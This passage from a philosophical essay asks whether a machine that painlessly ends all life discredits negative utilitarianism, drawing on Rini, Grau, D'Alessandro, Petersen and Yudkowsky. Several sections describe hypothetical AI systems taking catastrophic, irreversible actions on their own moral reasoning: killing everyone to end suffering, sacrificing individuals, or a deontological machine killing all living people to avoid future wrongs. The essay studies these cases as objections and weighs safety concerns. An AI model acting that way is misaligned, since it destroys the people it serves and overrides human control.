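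Power affects which options an agent has, but not how the theory ranks them. It seems a more promising way to distinguish machines from people, because an ordinary person cannot end the world painlessly, but the theory would rank that option the same way for anyone who had it. Similarly, a country's tax code might set a 99% rate on incomes larger than anyone in a certain village has ever earned. If a villager later earns that much, the code has not changed, so if the rate is outrageous then, it was already outrageous when nobody in the village had to pay it.

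One could instead deny that morality is the same for every kind of agent. Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, contrasts two traditions. On the "Celestial" view, which she finds in Plato, Kant and Sidgwick, moral standards apply to any agent who can make choices. On the "Organic" view, which she traces from Aristotle to Bernard Williams, morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of being, so robots might have a different morality from ours.

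Rini's example is a driverless car taking your two children to school. Three other children step into the road, and the car can avoid killing them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where your children will almost certainly drown. A Celestial utilitarian thinks the car should swerve and that your wish for it to drive on is an evolutionary accident. The Organic view is that your attachment to your children may be part of living well as a human being. The car has no children, so your reasons for driving on might not apply to it.

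The Organic view would let a defender confine her theory to people, but this is hard to reconcile with negative utilitarianism. Its supporters think suffering is bad whoever undergoes it and whoever could prevent it, which is difficult to present as a fact about human nature alone. The view also makes it harder to condemn the machine, because if machines have their own morality, the killing might be right by that morality and wrong only by ours.

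Rini doesn't think either view is a reliable guide to robot morality. She proposes treating intelligent machines somewhat like teenagers. They would start with our norms but could come to reject them, provided they gave reasons we find intelligible. She would intervene only when their actions risk obvious, immediate harm. That exception would cover a machine about to kill everyone, even if it gave intelligible reasons.

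### Robots without a life of their own

People also have families, friendships and ambitions that a moral theory may ask them to sacrifice. Williams thought that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity by requiring her to weigh these commitments impartially against everyone else's interests. Grau adds Susan Wolf's argument that someone who was as moral as possible would hardly have a life, because morality would leave no room for anything else she cared about. He also thinks that the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure doesn't fully answer Williams. Even if utilitarianism allows a man to save his wife without thinking about the general good, it still justifies saving her by the effects on the general good.

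Grau finds this objection powerful when the agents are human, but doubts that it has much weight for robots. A robot's designers largely decide whether it has commitments that could conflict with impartial morality. A nurse who works every night for her patients may miss her daughter's childhood, a loss that a robot nurse with no daughter and no wish for one would not suffer.

This difference between people and machines is real, but it suggests that utilitarianism might be too demanding for people and acceptable for robots. The defender wanted the opposite, a theory that holds for people and fails for a machine.

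Other objections concern the people an agent affects, and Grau argues that engineers cannot design these objections away. He quotes John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". An individual may sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit to herself later. A utilitarian extends this reasoning to society, so that one person's suffering can be worthwhile because of what others gain, even though the sufferer gets nothing in return. A man killed for his organs has the same complaint whether the surgeon is a human or a robot.

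Grau opposes building robots that would treat humans as utilitarians would. He is more open to robots treating each other that way if they can feel but lack an individual identity, since sacrificing one for the others would be more like sacrificing an animal. He also thinks it may be wrong to create a robot with a human-like self and then require it to suppress that self for the general good. Robots may also develop unpredictably, so he urges significant caution about trying to make one with a moral status like ours.

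On Grau's view, a machine that ends all life wrongs its victims in the same way a human ruler would. A strict negative utilitarian will reply that rights matter only through their effects on suffering. But if that reply is mistaken, it is mistaken for both the ruler and the machine.

### Believing a theory and refusing to build it

A defender can still say that her theory is true but that nobody should program it into a powerful machine. The second claim is about what engineers should do, so it doesn't require a separate morality for machines. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a machine can follow a respectable moral theory and still be unsafe, meaning that it unduly harms or endangers people. When the possible harm is catastrophic, he thinks safety should come first.

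Part of his reason is that we could never be sure we had built a moral machine. We would need to be confident that the theory is correct, that the training put it into the machine, that the machine applies it correctly to particular cases, and that the machine approximates it well when it can't be applied directly. If we were 95% sure of each, and the four were independent, we would be only about 81% sure of all four. Human extinction is also irreversible, so we could not correct a mistake.

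A negative utilitarian can use most of this argument. Suppose she is certain of the theory but only 95% sure of each of the other three things. The chance that something has gone wrong is then about 14%. A faulty machine might, for example, fill the galaxy with minds in pain. If an error would add more than about six times as much suffering as a successful machine would remove, then by her own theory she should not build the machine.

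However, her refusal depends on the risk of error. The criterion of rightness applies to engineers too, so if she knew that the machine would work and that no alternative would lead to less suffering, she would have a duty to build it.

William D'Alessandro gives other reasons that would hold even then. He cites Dale Dorsey, who argues that an act can be morally required without being what one ought to do all things considered. On this view, someone could accept that morality favours extinction and still have stronger non-moral reasons to keep humanity going. D'Alessandro also cites Williams's story of wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought we would be right to resist them out of something like loyalty to humanity. A defender who appeals to these reasons can keep her moral theory and oppose the machine, but she must either treat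 the theory as less important or recognise a duty that it leaves out.

### Whether the machine would reason its way to ethics

The philosopher Steve Petersen questions whether a superintelligent machine would keep such a terrible goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues, roughly, as follows:

1. Programmers cannot fully specify a complex goal in advance.
2. The machine therefore has to learn what its final goal is.
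3. It learns best by looking for coherence among its beliefs and possible versions of the goal.
4. A coherent agent needs goals that remain consistent over time.
5. Software can copy and modify itself, so the machine will find no sharp line between its future self and its other successors.
6. It will likewise see itself as the successor of its human designers, and take their goals into account when working out its own.

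Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify what counts as a paperclip. Petersen asks whether staples count, or paperclips only 20 nanometres long, or ordinary ones in a world with no paper or people left. A machine that considered why its designers wanted paperclips would see that they wanted useful ones, and would be much less threatening.

The step about consistency over time draws on Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Sharon Street's version, a woman named Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks Hortense is more like two agents in conflict than one rational agent with an odd preference. He wants to show that intelligence and final goals are harder to separate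 than Bostrom supposes.

Designers also inherit goals from other people, so the machine will find no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and everyone else's. It will try to reconcile them all, which Petersen says is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. The instruction "minimise suffering" is at least as vague as "maximise paperclips". If Petersen is right, a machine trying to work out what the instruction means would notice that people want less suffering in their lives and that nearly all of them want to go on living.

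Coherence alone would not guarantee this. Petersen acknowledges Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering, so he relies on the machine's beliefs about its successors and predecessors. But a machine whose beliefs led it to see no deep division between one person and another might be more willing to sacrifice some of us for the rest. Petersen regards such impartiality as the beginning of ethics, whereas Grau, following Rawls, thinks that ignoring the division between persons makes utilitarian robots dangerous.

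Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Six independent steps, each about 82% likely, would give the same figure, so a reader can find every step plausible and still expect the argument to fail. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly. If someone could define suffering as precisely as a paperclip of a given alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal. His argument gives reason to think a negative utilitarian machine is less likely, but a critic can still stipulate one.

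### Is the machine a fair test?

Critics sometimes test a moral theory by asking whether its supporters would give it to a powerful machine. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes meeting people who think they know the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe. According to LessWrong's rerun of the post, these people let their other preferences decide which acts they use the goal to justify, and they would justify different acts if they followed the goal alone.

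For example, a man may say that only happiness matters, but object that being kept permanently drugged and cheerful would not be "real" happiness. By "real" he may mean that he also wants friends, knowledge and some say in what happens to him. Other people would infer this, but a machine that had only his stated principle would not. When he imagines such a machine, he has to either state these other values or accept the drug.

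Imagining a machine that follows a theory can also expose decisions the theory leaves open. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) discuss many "free variables" in consequentialist theories, on which people's intuitions conflict. A programmer who wanted a consequentialist machine would have to settle them. Programming a theory with prohibitions would require similar decisions. D'Alessandro points out that a machine that must avoid every act with any chance of causing serious harm can do practically nothing. If it may take small risks, somebody has to specify how small, and which option it should choose when every option exceeds the limit.

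But a person can believe a moral theory and still refuse to give it to a machine. Toby Ord, commenting under *Fake Utility Functions*, had strong reservations about putting "happiness" into an AI, given his uncertainty and the harm a mistake could do, but he did not think this made it obviously false that happiness is all that matters. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a theory, and giving it to a machine would gain 100 units of value if she is right and lose 10,000 if she is wrong. The expected result is 90 − 1,000, a loss of 910 units, so she should refuse even though she thinks the theory is very probably true.

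She might also refuse because she doesn't know how to put the theory into code, or because she expects the machine to get its facts wrong. The critic can't tell from her refusal alone which reason she has, and it counts directly against the theory only if she refuses because the theory would approve of something terrible.

The test also causes trouble for the consequentialist's opponents. D'Alessandro considers a common principle in deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. According to this principle, the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child causes all the pains and pleasures of the child's life. Unless the pleasures greatly outweigh the pains, the principle seems to forbid having children.

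A machine with this principle might expect people to use it to help settle the galaxy, which would create perhaps 10²³ new beings. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, it might kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now, since it would otherwise help to create about ten trillion beings for each person killed. Many deontologists would say that nobody may commit a wrong now to avoid committing more later, though D'Alessandro cites several who disagree. The example shows that adopting a theory with rules against harm does not by itself make a machine safe.

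Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on proofs by ethicists about objectives that cannot be reduced to one another, and argues that a general AI should not have a utility function. If he is right, a theory may be unsuitable for programming as a single formula even if it gives people good guidance.

In *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, Mukerji thinks films can work as thought experiments, because viewers can compare what a theory implies with what seems right to them. But he denies that VIKI, the machine in *I, Robot*, could justify sacrificing people from the three laws alone. She would need a further law that put humanity ahead of individuals, which appears in Asimov's fiction but not in the film. Viewers who reject the three laws because of what VIKI does are therefore rejecting them for a conclusion they don't imply.

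A critic can make the test fairer by stipulating that the programmers stated the theory correctly, that the machine has its facts right, and that nothing malfunctions, and then asking whether what the machine does is wrong. But then the machine plays the same role in the argument as Smart's ruler, and the case is open to the same doubts about intuitions in strange circumstances. Using a machine may help readers set aside the suspicion that the ruler is cruel or hungry for power. It may also distract them, because many people would hate to have a machine decide their fate even if it decided well. The critic can check for this by replacing the machine with a kind, well-informed woman who does the same thing for the same reason. If the killing still seems wrong, the problem is not that a machine did it.
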